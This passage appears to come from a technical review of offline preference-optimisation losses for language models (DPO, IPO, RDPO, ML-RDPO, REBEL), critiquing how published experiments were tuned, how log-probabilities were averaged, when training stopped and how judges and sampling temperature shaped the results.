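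Both losses had an additional KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, so neither run used the pure objective from the theory. The penalty was evidently too weak to prevent the logistic collapse.

Removing the reference policy made less difference than changing the loss. With the squared loss, the version with a reference was consistently slightly better. With the logistic loss, the version without a reference was slightly better early on, and the version with one did better only after both had collapsed.

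### Do ratings and labels work better together?

In 2026, Viano and colleagues compared all the offline targets on larger models. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings as the rewards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, giving six comparisons.

RDPO, which adds the rating gap to DPO's loss as an offset, came first in three comparisons and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO, which adds distillation's loss to DPO's, did best on AlpacaEval for Mistral and Zephyr. Both methods had higher average win rates than DPO, IPO and distillation.

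In the version of UltraFeedback that Viano and colleagues used, the preferred response is the one with the higher rating. The label therefore adds nothing to the two ratings, and ML-RDPO's assumption that labels and ratings have independent errors doesn't hold. So this result can't confirm that ratings and labels contain complementary information, although it seems to. If combining them helps on these data, it must be because of something in the training process.

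ML-RDPO's settings point the same way. Viano and colleagues chose V = 0.01 for the variance of the rating errors, which makes the loss

−log σ(βh) + 50(d − βh)², where d is the rating gap.

The slope of the first term is never more than 1, so this term can move the best value of βh at most 0.01 away from d. With the same β, ML-RDPO and distillation should therefore have nearly identical solutions. Yet ML-RDPO won more often on average, and Viano and colleagues needed a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ to get good results from distillation, compared with 10⁻⁶ for most other methods. The difference in performance probably comes from optimisation or implementation, not from the target.

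RDPO's settings also weaken the KL penalty, so a DPO run with β = 0.05 would help separate the effect of the target from that of the weaker penalty.

The tests with corrupted ratings support the theory more clearly. Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs. RDPO's performance fell quickly when the ratings had a large weight (β₁ = 1/40), but hardly changed when the weight was smaller (β₁ = 1/10). Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect. This matches the prediction that less accurate ratings should get less weight. ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral-7B when half the ratings were missing.

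### Tuning can decide the winner

A fair comparison tunes each method's coefficient separately. Fisch and colleagues came closest to this, trying seven values of β for each DPO variant and for distillation, and seven values of τ for IPO, then choosing among them on validation data. The best β for the DPO-based methods and the best τ for IPO varied with the length bias, so a single default would have favoured some methods on some datasets.

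Viano and colleagues tuned the methods less evenly. They tried five values of β₁ for RDPO and five of V for ML-RDPO on Zephyr-7B, then reused the best ones for the other two models. They left DPO at the common default of β = 0.1. Zephyr is also one of the three test models, so tuning on it gave their own methods an advantage there.

Gao and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 and report that it worked best in all their experiments, although their first Llama-3 round used a value a million times larger. They list no β for DPO in that experiment, so it is hard to know how well DPO was tuned.

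The title of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) implies that methods in this family, which includes DPO and IPO, are hard to tell apart. The near tie on the helpfulness data fits that view, but the collapse in Agarwal and colleagues' long runs and the results with biased data don't. Better tuning might have narrowed the gaps between methods in both cases.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

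The theory uses the probability of a complete response, so code should add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Some IPO code averages them instead, which changes the meaning of τ. Viano and colleagues averaged them and used τ = 0.8, which gives a target margin of 0.625. That target applies per token, so for two 200-token responses it corresponds to a summed margin of 125.

Averaging also changes the population solution, and no choice of τ can undo this when responses differ in length. If the pairs are independent draws from μ, the solution for a response y with |y| tokens becomes

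π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(|y| × [p(y≻μ)/τ + c]),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In ordinary IPO the corresponding constant is the same for every response, so it has no effect on their relative probabilities. Here the length multiplies it.

Suppose responses A, B and C have 10, 20 and 10 tokens. People are evenly divided between A and B, and always prefer both to C. With uniform μ and π_ref, ordinary IPO with τ = 0.5 gives A and B a probability of 42% each and C 16%. Averaged IPO with τ = 5 has the same margin between A and C, but it gives A 39%, B 46% and C 14%, with B above A only because B is longer.

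A comparison between DPO and averaged IPO therefore tests both a length correction and a change of loss. Averaging may still be useful in practice, for example because it stops long responses from dominating the loss. But the earlier sections derived the equivalence to win-rate regression only for IPO without averaging.

### When training stops

Developers stop training long before it reaches the exact minimisers in the theorems. This affects DPO most, because its margins would otherwise keep growing. If Agarwal and colleagues had compared the best checkpoint from each run, the gap between the objectives would have been much smaller than it was at the end of training. Their result therefore mainly shows what happens when training continues too long.

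Fisch and colleagues used validation data to select models during training, and in their experiments DPO improved on the starting model at every level of length bias. With good validation data, a developer can avoid much of the instability of the logistic loss. The squared loss is more useful when the developer can't tell when to stop training.

### What the judge rewards

Length affects almost every evaluation here, but not always in the same direction. Fisch and colleagues' oracle tends to favour longer summaries, whereas Agarwal and colleagues told their judge that it was an expert who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". If DPO's summaries grew longer during training, as its answers did in Guo and colleagues' experiments, this instruction would have made DPO's decline look worse. But the sharp fall in the probabilities of good responses doesn't depend on the judge, so the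 logistic run did become unstable.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model OpenChat-3.5 with REBEL and with APA, an earlier method that also trains on reward-model scores. REBEL scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval (17.3% against APA's 14.7%) but lower on the raw score (12.8% against 14.2%).

Sampling temperature also affects the comparison. For summarisation, Gao and colleagues list a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most probable next token nearly every time. The theorems describe the full distribution, at a temperature of 1. Two policies with the same most probable summaries can look alike at low temperature even if they spread the rest of their probability very differently. Conversely, a small change in probabilities can change which summary is most probable, and so change the judge's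 verdict.
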